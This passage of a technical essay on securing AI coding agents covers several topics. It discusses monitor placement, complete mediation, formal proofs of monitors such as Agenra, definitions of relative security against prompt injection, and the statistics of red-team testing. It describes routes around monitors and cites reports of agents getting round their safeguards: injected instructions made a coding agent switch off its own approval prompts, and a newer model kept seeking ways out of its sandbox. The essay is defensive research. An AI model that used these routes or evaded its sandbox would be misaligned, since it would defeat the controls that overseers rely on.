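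A check in the operating system's kernel intercepts system calls, which every program needs to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Errico rates this as the hardest of the four to bypass, because a program would have to exploit the kernel or run outside the monitored environment. *ClawLess* (2026) takes this approach and notes that the system call interface has become very stable, unlike agents' tools. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies it to coding agents. The monitor stops each system call before the kernel executes it, settles common cases from a fixed profile and asks a language model whether the rest are necessary and safe, while a separate proxy handles network requests. Some decisions therefore have the weaknesses of models described earlier, but the monitor intercepts every system call regardless of how well the model judges them.

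A kernel check has little information about an action's purpose. It can detect that a program opened a connection, but not that the program is sending an email, and it usually can't read encrypted traffic. A kernel check alone therefore does not satisfy AARM's conformance requirements.

Customers of a hosted agent don't control its code, its network or the machine it runs on. Errico proposes a hook inside the vendor's systems that requests a decision from the customer's policy service before each tool call runs. The customer has to trust the vendor to call the hook every time. If the vendor offers no hook, the customer can put a check on the services that the agent acts on. That check covers every request to those services, whoever sends it, but none of the agent's other actions.

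Errico's ratings for resistance to bypass rise from the framework to the gateway to the kernel, while the ratings for understanding what an action means fall. This is a good reason to combine the layers, as Errico recommends. The ratings are judgements about designs, because AARM is a specification with no implementation, and experiments offer little help so far. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers. Five proposed ways to isolate agents and six proposed access controls, but none of the eleven compared its mechanism with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark.

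### A tool-call proxy and a machine boundary

Two designs from 2026 show how much a claim of complete mediation can depend on where the monitor is placed. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, a gateway for MCP tools that runs in a separate process from the model. Each call passes through four sets of rules, any of which can block it. The rules cover fixed limits (such as protected file paths), the origin of the data in the call, constraints derived from the tool's description, and the operator's permissions.

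The monitor tracks origins with a graph of which results fed into which later calls. A call receives the lowest trust level of anything it depends on, so text from an untrusted email stays untrusted after another tool has summarised it. The graph also includes refusals, because a refusal can give an agent information about what the rule protects.

Chinaei claims complete mediation because the monitor is the only proxy between the agent and its tool servers and the deployment model has no other path. Later in the paper, Chinaei calls this routing "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee." The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python with no language model in it, and one person could read all of it. It blocked three constructed attacks that a simpler version missed, and 45 unit tests exercise the same decision logic, but neither the attacks nor the unit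 tests show whether calls can avoid the monitor.

The assumption that no path avoids the monitor may well hold for an assistant that handles email through three MCP tools and can't run code. It fails for a coding agent with a shell, because one permitted shell call can start a program that does almost anything. The monitor could refuse all shell calls, but then the agent would be of little use.

*Kairos* assumes an agent that can run any code. The agent's tools, its memory and every process it starts are inside a small virtual machine, and the monitor runs outside it on the host computer. The virtual machine has three channels to the outside, one each for files in the working directory, the network and the user's terminal. A change to a file crosses the file channel in the same form whether it came from a declared tool, a shell command or a script the agent wrote. The designers therefore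 only have to list the channels, without predicting how the agent will act.

They state three guarantees. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the monitor makes bad decisions.

Deciding well is harder at this boundary than at the tool interface, because the monitor sees file operations and web requests without the names of the tools behind them, and a policy can express fewer rules about them. Deferring a decision helps. The monitor keeps a deferred file change in a separate layer that only the agent can read, and it holds a deferred request at a proxy while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. If the agent installs a script that runs at every commit, for example, the monitor can wait to see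 whether the script tries to send out a private key. The monitor has to decide immediately on a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the answer. It decides most effects using a written policy. A language model or a person decides the deferred ones but cannot overturn a refusal under the policy.

On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for planted instructions, the design reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence. When the monitor refused everything it would have deferred, security stayed about the same, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the test had no machine boundary, and the researchers passed the simulated calls to the monitor through an adapter. The percentages are therefore evidence about the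 policy and the judge, while the claim that no path avoids the monitor rests only on the design.

That claim has exceptions too. It assumes that the three channels are the only ones and that the host and monitor work correctly, and it excludes virtual machine escapes and covert channels. The proxy decrypts and logs traffic to the model provider but always releases it, because the design assumes that the provider does not collude with an attacker. The monitor also does not observe the virtual machine's own disk, which holds the agent's credentials.

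So both designs assume that no path avoids the monitor. This assumption is considerably easier to check in *Kairos*, where it concerns the configuration of one virtual machine, than in Chinaei's design, where it concerns everything the agent's tools might do. But *Kairos* has a larger trusted computing base. The code that creates the virtual machine, shares files with it and runs the host is far longer than 910 lines, though Chinaei's monitor also needs an operating system underneath it.

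### The coding agent's routes

The table lists the coding agent's more obvious routes and what a monitor in each place could observe before the action takes effect. The entries apply to a setup in which the gateway carries every declared tool and the proxy at the machine boundary decrypts web traffic. "Command only" means the monitor receives the text of a command but not the actions of the program the command starts.

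| Route | Framework | Gateway | Kernel | Machine boundary | Hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file tool writes a file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shell command writes a file | Command only | Command only | Yes | Yes | No |
| An install script writes a file | Command only | Command only | Yes | Yes | No |
| A program contacts a web address | Command only | Command only | Address only | Yes | No |
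| The scaffold sends text to the model's provider | No | No | Address only | Yes | No |
| A declared tool changes a repository | Yes | Yes | Address only | Yes | Yes |
| A shell command changes a repository | Command only | Command only | Address only | Yes | Yes |
| Someone uses a copied credential on another machine | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A push starts an automated job on the hosting site | No | No | No | No | Yes |

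The machine boundary covers the most routes, and it can protect files as well as observe access to them. If the virtual machine shares only the project directory with the host, a write anywhere else goes to the virtual machine's own disk and never reaches the owner's files. This enforces the owner's first rule without any decision by the monitor.

Only the hosting site can observe the last two routes. If the owner and the agent use the same credential, however, the site's check cannot distinguish their requests.

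### Removing routes

Removing routes is often a better way to close the gaps than adding monitors. Suppose the credential sits in the agent's environment, and the developer uses the standard settings that tell programs to send web traffic through a proxy. Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that some programs ignore these settings and connect directly. The claim that all traffic passes through the proxy therefore depends on every program that the agent might install or write obeying the settings.

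Now suppose the developer runs the agent in a container with no network interface, and gives it a single socket that leads to a proxy on the host. A program that ignores the proxy settings simply fails to connect. The developer also moves the credential out of the container and into the proxy, which adds it to permitted requests. An argument for the owner's second rule is now possible:

1. The container's only connection to the outside leads to the proxy.
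2. Only the proxy holds a credential that can change anything on the hosting site.
3. The site rejects any change that comes without such a credential.
4. The proxy forwards changes only if they are for the test repository.

It follows that no request from the agent can directly change another repository, whatever programs the agent runs. The argument replaces a claim about an unlimited number of programs with four claims about a particular installation. Someone can check each of them, and none is about the model or its tools.

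Anthropic notes that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, so a reviewer has to search the project's files before accepting the second premise. The fourth premise fails if the proxy decides by hostname alone, as the one built into Claude Code's sandbox does. To fix this, the developer can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic, or give the agent a tool that passes its git commands to a service outside the container, which adds the credential. If the site offers a credential that works only for the test repository, using it would be simpler still, because the site would enforce the rule itself.

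Removing routes also makes a developer's mistakes easier to notice. Khan built a gate that holds actions until someone decides on them, but it works only if each tool calls the gate before acting. If a developer forgets to connect a tool that has ordinary network access, the tool acts without a check and nobody notices. If the only route leads to the gate, the same tool produces an error the first time it tries to reach the network.

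A developer has to repeat the exercise for every channel besides the network. Khan had a stand-in for an unconnected tool try to write a file, open a local socket and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without restrictions, but the kernel refused all three once Khan restricted the tool's system calls. Khan still describes complete mediation as an obligation on whoever deploys the gate, since mediation of any channel they leave unrestricted depends on tools behaving as intended.

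### Between the check and the action

Even a monitor on every path can approve one action while the system carries out another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. In Son's design, the gateway examines the text of a file path, and the tool later works out which file the path refers to. If another process makes the path refer to a different file in the meantime, the tool acts on a file that the gateway didn't check. Son's design prevents this when an agent does one thing at a time, but Son leaves concurrent work out of scope, and coding agents often run several processes at once.

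Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey are mainly about this gap. One tested agents on 66 tasks and combined several countermeasures, which reduced the rate of such flaws by only a third, from 12% to 8%.

Rashidi argues that the same defect appears whenever a system checks something once and trusts it from then on. For example, a permission for one subtask may outlast the subtask, or a tool server may change a tool's description after the user has approved it. Chinaei's monitor partly defends against changes to tools by recording a fingerprint of each tool's input format at the first call and refusing later calls if the format has changed. It would not detect a server that keeps the format but changes what the tool does.

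Design can narrow the gap. Khan's gate ensures that a connected tool acts only after the gate has released the action, but it still depends on the tool to perform the action it reported to the gate. A monitor that carries out the action itself removes that dependence. When the proxy in *Kairos* holds a request and later sends it, the agent cannot alter the request in between. But the target can change during the wait. If the proxy waits an hour before sending a request to delete a branch, a colleague may add work to that branch in the meantime.

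### Shared services in the trusted computing base

The four premises for the coding agent rely on components that they barely cover, including the kernel. A container uses the host's kernel, so a flaw there could let a program escape the container. Anthropic suggests gVisor, which handles most system calls itself before they reach the host's kernel, or a virtual machine with its own kernel. Neither removes the dependence completely. A virtual machine relies on the software that creates it and imitates its hardware devices, and that software can have flaws too.

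The proxy matters even more after the redesign. It holds the credential, reads the decrypted traffic and applies the policy, so a single flaw in it could defeat both of its purposes. If the proxy also loads its policy from a repository the agent is allowed to edit, the agent can change the rules through a permitted action. Errico includes the policy store and the process people use to write policies among the things AARM has to trust.

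Services that existed before the agent are easier to overlook, because nobody installed them as security controls. Many hosting sites start automated jobs when someone pushes code. Such a job may run the agent's code on the site's machines with a credential that gives access to other repositories. The job could then change another repository even though the push obeys the policy and all four premises hold. To prevent this, the owner would have to turn these jobs off for the test repository or limit their credentials.

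A permitted web address can also provide a path around the monitor. Anthropic advises developers to make sure that an agent can't use an allowed domain to trigger further requests or to pass data out. A package server that fetches files from other addresses on request is, in effect, a route to those addresses. The same may be true of the model's provider if it offers web search or file storage on its own servers. *Kairos* assumes that the provider does not collude with an attacker, but this would not cover an honest provider whose ordinary features relay data.

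### Coverage relative to a list of assumptions

A successful design argument proves that if its assumptions hold, every effect of the listed kinds passes through the monitor. For the coding agent, the assumptions now include the four premises, a container that the agent cannot escape, no automated jobs with wider access, and no relay among the permitted addresses. They also include a correct policy, an assumption that, according to Rashidi, underlies every enforcement mechanism in the survey.

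The conditional is useful because reviewers can divide up the assumptions and look for suitable evidence on each. An administrator can confirm in a few minutes that a container has no network interface. The settings for automated jobs on the hosting site have to be rechecked from time to time, because the site's administrators can change them without telling anyone who works on the agent. When the developer adds a tool, a reviewer can ask which assumptions it affects instead of starting the analysis over.

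Some of the argument's assumptions are about how code behaves, and a design review can't verify those. For example, the argument depends on the proxy interpreting each request the same way the hosting site does. If the two interpret an unusual request differently, the proxy may approve a change to the test repository that the site applies to another one. A reviewer couldn't discover this even from an accurate diagram of every connection.

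## Formal proof: what has been proved about monitors and what is assumed

There are too many possible requests to test each one, but a mathematical proof can show that a proxy's code interprets all of them the same way the hosting site does.

### What a machine-checked proof contains

Take the rule that the coding agent may write only inside the project directory. Suppose the enforcement layer has a function called *allow*, which receives the text of a file path and answers yes or no. A proof about it needs a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the function should do, and an implementation, which is the code. A theorem links them:

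$$\text{for every path } p:\quad \mathit{allow}(p)=\text{yes}\;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ is inside the project directory}$$

The developer writes the proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle/HOL or Rocq, which checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The reader therefore doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The reader still has to trust the checker, and usually the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions. The definition of "inside the project directory" also has to be correct. A definition that compares only text accepts any path that begins with the directory's name. If part of that path is a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, the write can happen outside the directory even though the proof is valid. The theorem also covers only the results *allow* returns, so it doesn't apply to a write that happens without a call to *allow*.

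The Orange Book's class A1 and the Common Criteria's EAL7 required proofs about designs, while some recent proofs about agents cover the code that makes the decisions.

### One call through Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor for tool calls whose decision-making core is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The proofs are about the same functions that decide on live calls.

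The main example is an agent that has to email the public part of a private report to Alice once. Before the agent starts, the application installs the rules. The body of the email must be public and must come from Sanitize, an operation that picks out approved fields. The recipient must be the address that a designated directory lookup returns, and the agent gets one attempt.

1. The agent reads the report and runs Sanitize on it. The core records the original as confidential and the result as public. The agent receives a handle for each, meaning a reference to a stored value that it can't alter.
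2. The agent looks up Alice, and the core stores her address as the only permitted recipient. If a later lookup returns a different address, the core cancels the permission for the rest of the task.
3. The agent proposes to send the email and names the handles for the body and the recipient. Python code translates the handles into the core's own identifiers and forwards the call.
4. The core retrieves the stored values. It checks their classification, the origin of the body, the actual address and the number of attempts left. Both the user's list of permissions and a separate list for the application must allow the call.
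5. If every check passes, the core deducts the attempt, and only then does the Python code run the mail tool. A failed send still uses up the attempt, so the agent can't retry.
6. The Python code reports the result to the core, which records it before the agent receives a new handle.

Because the core looks up the stored values itself, the agent can't submit the private report while claiming to send the public summary. The checks are also fast. In three small applications, a whole workflow of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, at most about twice as long as with an unproved Python version.

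### What Agenra's proofs cover

Every guarantee in the table combines a proof about the deployed core with conditions that the proof takes for granted.

| Guarantee | What the Lean proofs cover | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An argument comes from the operation the policy names | The core's origin check accepts exactly the values with that origin | The application declared every input each tool uses, and the named operation works as intended |
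| Permissions and quotas limit the calls that the core admits | How the core charges quotas, records lookups and uses up approvals | The basic tests inside the rules are right, and every call goes through the monitor |
| A public email contains no private data, except what a trusted operation released | The core's records, for ordinary operations that leave a value's classification unchanged | The sources have correct labels, and the trusted operation really removes the secrets |
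| A revised policy still permits every workflow that the old one did | The core's behaviour, once Lean has checked a certificate for the revision | Calls happen one at a time, and services return the same results under both policies |
| A search finds every violation up to a set number of calls | The search procedure, which runs the core's own functions | The application listed every result its tools and reviewers could produce |

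The guarantee about revised policies addresses an easy mistake. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each. Its first permission covers one deletion of B, and its second covers one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, the monitor counts this against the first permission that fits. Only the permission for A remains, so the agent can no longer delete B, which the original policy allowed, but can delete A a second time, which it forbade.

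Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions to test their checks. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that did not. A certified policy can still be unsafe. Raising the email quota from one to two passes the check because every old workflow still works, but it also lets the agent send a second email.

Much still has to be trusted, including Lean's compiler and runtime and the Python code that translates policies, carries calls to the core and runs the tools. The application must correctly describe what each tool does and how sensitive each source is, and any scanners must do what their makers claim. When a human reviewer approves a call, the core checks that the approval exists and is unused, but it can't check whether the reviewer judged well.

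Protection from tampering is also on the trusted list. The boundary between the agent and the monitor relies on Python's way of identifying objects within one process, so it has the weakness that Son described in checks that share the agent's process. The coding agent would therefore need a sandbox around its tools before Agenra's proofs could provide much assurance about it.

### Security relative to an agent that ignores injections

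Agenra's theorems concern whether a monitor follows its policy, not which policies protect an agent against prompt injection. Two papers from November 2026 define that protection precisely and prove which designs provide it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security by comparing the agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Both agents run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixed before the agent read anything untrusted. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is one the reference agent also has. A stricter definition, requiring that nothing an attacker observes depend on the user's private data, would rule out useful agents such as a calendar assistant, which reveals the user's availability by design when it answers meeting requests.

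Suppose an attacker's email tells the calendar assistant to send the user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. This is allowed under the definition because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the email also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, that violates the definition, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

In symbols, let $O$ be the real agent with its monitor and $V$ the reference agent with the same monitor. For a run $r$, let $\mathrm{Sec}(r)$ be the secrets the agent reads, $\mathrm{Act}(r)$ the content the attacker supplies and $\mathrm{Obs}(r)$ what the attacker observes. Two runs form a leak if the attacker supplies the same content in both but observes different things:

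$$\mathrm{leak}(r_1,r_2)\;:\;\mathrm{Act}(r_1)=\mathrm{Act}(r_2)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Obs}(r_1)\neq\mathrm{Obs}(r_2)$$

The agent $O$ is relatively secure if, for all runs $r_1,r_2$ of $O$,

$$\mathrm{leak}(r_1,r_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\, v_1,v_2 \text{ of } V:\ \mathrm{leak}(v_1,v_2)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{Sec}(v_i)=\mathrm{Sec}(r_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,2$$

where each $v_i$ also starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as $r_i$. The attacker's content may differ between $r_i$ and $v_i$, which is why a genuine meeting request can match an injected one.

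The main theorem concerns a fence, a monitor rule that takes tools away from the agent at its first read of untrusted content. Let $I$ be the tools that an injected instruction can call, $R$ the tools that the fence removes, and $G$ the tools that a trusted input can grant. Then

$$I\subseteq R\ \text{ and }\ G\cap R=\varnothing\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;O \text{ is relatively secure}$$

for every plan and for every choice of which texts the model obeys and when. The proof runs the two agents side by side. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to obey. After it, the monitor denies every injected call and its own state stays the same, so the reference agent can simply wait until the real one returns to the plan. The attacker receives the same messages from both.

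The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't time its obedience according to a secret or the monitor's answers. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing, and doesn't learn of refusals. The version above covers runs that end. For an agent that runs forever, the model must also eventually stop obeying injections.

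A fence can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. For example, an agent can't answer an email it has read if the fence removes the sending tool. This isn't a failure under relative security, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### Verdicts on known designs

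An injection can also make an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore adds relative integrity. If two runs have the same trusted inputs but differ in what the agent did, or in when it did it relative to those inputs, the reference agent must be able to produce each of them. For example, relative integrity allows an agent that pays an invoice to obey the injected line "change the payee to Mallory", because an invoice could have named Mallory. It forbids the agent from obeying "also pay Mallory £1000", because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.

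Relative robustness is stricter than the other two properties combined because it requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both a leak and the actions that went with it.

| Design | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, private data and a tool for fetching web pages | No | No | No |
| Remove risky tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
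| Remove them after that read | No | No | No |
| Return them while an old email is still in the model's context | No | No | No |
| Return them only in a fresh session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allow web requests only to listed addresses | Yes | No | No |
| Mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it | No | No | No |
| User approves the next use of a tool | No | No | No |
| User approves the exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
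| A second model without tools reads untrusted text | No | Yes | No |
| The same, with tags that stop private data from leaving | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two rows about approval are the most useful for designing approval prompts. If the user approves the next email rather than the exact email, an injected instruction can use the approval first and send something else. Approving the exact email limits an injected call to sending that email, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret equals the approved text. The tagged design in the last row gets its verdicts by blocking the honest reply as well.

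Many of the verdicts cover one small model of an agent and one attack on it, so "yes" often means only that the design withstands that attack. The results for fences, however, hold for every plan. The "no" for marking untrusted text rests on the assumption that the attacker chooses what the model obeys, and it doesn't show how often a real model would ignore the marking.

A larger limitation is that both papers deal only with agents that follow a plan fixed in advance. An agent whose model chooses every call has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. The papers therefore don't cover the coding agent or most coding agents on the market. A fence would also suit these agents badly, because an agent may read a stranger's web page or package in its first minute, and the rule would then remove its access to the shell.

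### Twenty person-years and 123 libraries

For decades the main objection to proof was the effort it took. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, a verified operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, Chinaei's 910-line monitor would take about two person-years, and the 194,000-line kernel behind Son's gateway more than four hundred. Effort rarely grows in exact proportion to size, but the comparison shows how much work is saved by keeping a monitor "small enough", as Anderson required.

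AI has greatly reduced the time and human effort that formal proofs take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. A verification company called Theorem translated material from Rocq to Lean and proved the translation correct. Theorem's *lf-lean* puts the speedup over manual verification at 350 times. People had to define the specification generator only once, regardless of the number of translations.

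In October 2026 the two companies published proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Published counts of the proof text range from 180 million lines, in Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), to a billion, in Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Nobody will read that much text, so the value of the proofs depends on what the theorems state.

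EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz feeds data to a library. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error. (A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers commonly use such errors to take over software.) The programs are single-threaded, and the proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

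The theorems don't prove that a library computes the right answer. They also don't cover functions that the test programs never reach, or the same library compiled for the x86 processors that most servers use. Work on x86 has started, and Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. Proofs about compiled code also remove the need to trust the compiler.

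Suppose the coding agent's proxy used one of these libraries to parse requests. A proof like this would help rule out an attack in which the agent takes control of the proxy by sending a malformed request. That is valuable evidence that the proxy is tamperproof, but a proxy that approved every request would satisfy the same theorem.

### The specification gap

As proofs become easier to produce, critics of formal verification have concentrated on what the proofs are about. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification firm, discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code had an AI model formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the fixes but deny that such an exercise shows the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own formal model and specification. Keles likewise points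 out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

The objection to proof is that it moves the weakness into the specification and the surrounding unproved software, while the word "verified" discourages people from looking there. Agenra's history supports this objection. Its original policy for the report task required the email to be public but did not require it to come from Sanitize, so unrelated public text, including text an attacker had written, could go to Alice. Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra with live agents under this policy and compared it with an unproved guard they had written by hand. Fixed attacks made one unprotected model send the raw report in 15 of 20 trials, and either guard reduced this to none. But when the researchers later replayed the recorded calls, Agenra's original policy allowed five that it should have blocked, while the handwritten guard allowed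 none.

The core worked correctly throughout, and adding the missing one-line rule to the policy blocked all five. The corrected policy still lets the agent run Sanitize on an attacker's text and send the result, unless the developer adds another rule about what Sanitize may receive.

Developers can also err in choosing a definition of security. Dongol replayed recorded answers from a game in which a model guards an account with a secret code, and added a private record behind each account. The same 18-character phrase opened 43 selected accounts, though it contained none of their codes. This attack doesn't violate relative security or relative integrity, because an honest user who knows a code gets the same response. It violates only relative robustness, because no single input would open all the accounts if an ordinary program compared the input with each account's stored code. So a developer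 could have proved the two weaker properties and still shipped a login that anyone with the right phrase could pass.

Defenders of proof reply that it reduces what people have to trust and states it explicitly. This is a good reply, but a limited one. Leip's approach removes the compiler from what must be trusted, and Agenra lists its assumptions explicitly enough for a reviewer to check each one. The handwritten guard depended on many of the same things, plus every line of its own logic. Formal work can also expose assumptions that people would otherwise miss. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent gives up its sending tool after reading an email but before reading a secret. An injected call can still send private data left in memory from an earlier session, even though this sequence looks safe.

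But stating an assumption protects nobody until someone checks it. Agenra's designers could have noticed the missing rule by reading their policy, but the five calls show how easily people overlook one. Proof still seems worth having for a small enforcement layer, especially at current prices, but the effort it saves on the code should go into looking for flaws in the specification.

Checking the specification matters more when AI writes the proofs, because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof but no comparable tool rejects a specification that is too weak. Dongol, who used Claude Code to help produce the theorems and proofs, compared every definition and theorem in the first paper with its formal counterpart. People should make this comparison particularly carefully if an enforcement layer has to contain the same model that wrote its specification.

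### A correct decision that nobody asked for

Proof can cover some kinds of tampering if the formal model includes whatever the agent might change. Dongol modelled a reported flaw in GitHub's coding agent, in which hidden instructions made the agent turn off its own approval prompts by editing a settings file. The general theorem about fences requires that once the monitor starts to deny a class of calls, only a new session can end the denial. Here a permitted write could also end it, so the theorem did not apply. The proof succeeds if the agent loses write access to the settings before it reads anything untrusted, or if the settings are kept entirely out of its reach.

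Stored records can create a similar weakness. Dongol also verified C code for a device that issues one-time passwords and keeps a counter in storage outside its control. The counter was encrypted and protected against forgery, but the surrounding system could restore an old copy and make the device issue the same password twice. An enforcement layer that keeps its email quota in a file would have the same weakness if the agent could restore an earlier copy of that file.

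Neither Agenra nor Dongol's work on agents proves that every action reaches the monitor. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that all relevant actions pass through a point in their model. Dongol lists complete mediation among seven conditions that a deployment must meet, and adds that the conditions fail if the agent runs a browser outside the monitor's control.

Even a declared call can run after the core has correctly refused it. Some agent frameworks consult Agenra through a callback, a function that the framework runs before each tool. If the core refuses the call but the framework only logs an error and runs the tool anyway, the email is sent even though every theorem about the core still holds.

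For the coding agent, a developer could now prove a decision function like *allow* correct with modest effort. Proving that a package's install script can't write a file without calling that function would require a theorem about the software between the script and the disk, usually the kernel or the software that runs a virtual machine. A complete kernel can be proved correct, as seL4 was, but coding agents mostly run on Linux, which is thousands of times larger.

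## Testing and red-teaming: how much a clean result shows

Nobody has proved Linux correct, so for most of the software around a coding agent, the best evidence is that people attacked it and failed. A developer may run a set of attacks against the enforcement layer, or bring in a red team (testers who act as attackers), and then report how many attempts got through. If none did, the strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of attempts, but much more on how the testers chose them.

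### What a run of clean trials rules out

Suppose the layer lets through a fraction $p$ of some well-defined kind of attempt, and each trial is an independent random draw from attempts of that kind. The chance that $n$ trials in a row are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. A long clean run is therefore hard to reconcile with a high $p$. To get a number, choose a confidence level $c$ and find the failure rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only $1-c$:

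$$(1-p)^n = 1-c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-(1-c)^{1/n}$$

With $c=0.95$, any failure rate above this value would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the tester can report the value as an upper bound.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems as deployed, gives the number of trials without a failure needed to bound the failure rate at 95% confidence. It takes 29 to bound the rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. After $n$ trials without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many trials.

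Srivastava also wants the tester to fix the acceptable failure rate before the test starts. Otherwise a developer who hoped for 0.001 but only managed 300 trials could claim afterwards that 0.01 had been the goal. If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to bound the failure rate below 0.01 rises from 299 to 473. A developer can't avoid the extra trials by fixing the flaw and rerunning the same 299 attacks, because the developer has now adjusted the layer to pass them.

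### Forty-eight attacks out of forty-eight

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes an interception layer that patches the client libraries of 14 agent frameworks so that each tool call waits for a verdict. The layer extracts the text from the call's arguments, checks it for 22 patterns typical of attacks and then applies the developer's policy. The paper reports that the layer blocked all 48 attacks in a curated suite and raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

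If the 48 attacks were a random sample of the attacks the layer will face, the formula would give an upper bound of $1-0.05^{1/48}$, or about 6%, on the share that get through. The bounds for single categories are much looser. Only two of the attacks were attempts to send data out, and two clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 77%.

But Yuan and colleagues derived the suite from published attack techniques and earlier benchmarks rather than from a random sample, and six of its seven categories share a name with a category of pattern that the layer searches for. The test therefore mostly shows that the patterns catch what they were written to catch. That is a useful check on the code, but there is no obvious population of attacks to which the 6% applies. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants and that the layer does not defend against calls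 made outside the patched libraries. For the coding agent, this means the layer does not cover whatever an install script does once it is running. The suite tests only how the layer handles calls that reach it, so it provides no evidence about complete mediation.

The false-alarm rate is better evidence, because the 500 calls came from workflows that resembled real use. Treating them as a random sample gives a rate between 0.4% and 2.6%. But all six false alarms came from legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, so the rate would be far higher for an agent that writes such queries constantly and might be zero for one that never uses a database.

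### From a rate to a number of failures

A developer who has run 2,995 clean trials can claim a failure rate below 0.001. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the true rate is 0.001 per action, about ten actions a day get past the layer when they shouldn't, and the chance of a day without any is roughly 1 in 22,000. To expect no more than one failure a year, the developer would need a rate below about one in 3.65 million. Showing that would take about 11 million clean trials, or three years at the agent's own pace, and the scaffold would have changed hundreds of times by then.

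The expected number of failures depends on which actions count as trials, and Srivastava asks for every rate to be stated with its denominator. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and the layer can wrongly allow only those that break the policy. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 breaks the policy, the layer has to block ten a day. If it fails to block one in 1,000 of those, one gets through about every hundred days.

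That is more reassuring, but it also relies on the frequency of forbidden attempts, which depends on the model and its surroundings and can change suddenly. In the earlier experiment with two Qwen models, for example, changing the model behind the same monitor multiplied the number of successful attacks by six.

### An agent that searches

The formula suits a component that fails at random, such as a hard disk. A conventional monitor gives the same answer to the same request every time, so repeating a test adds no information. Its failure rate measures how often someone happens to pick a request that it handles wrongly, and that rate changes when an agent searches for such requests.

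Suppose one route in a thousand is unmediated and the agent tries routes at random. It needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find the gap, which takes less than three hours at 10,000 actions a day. An agent that remembers what worked will then use the same route again and succeed every time, so the attempts are not independent, and the 0.1% chance of success applies only until the agent finds the gap. A real search would probably be quicker, since the agent can also learn from refusals.

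How far agents search for ways around a restriction seems to vary with the model. OpenAI reports that when a sandbox blocked its earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user, but a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Tests with the earlier models would have produced many clean runs, but these would have been weak evidence of how the newer model would behave.

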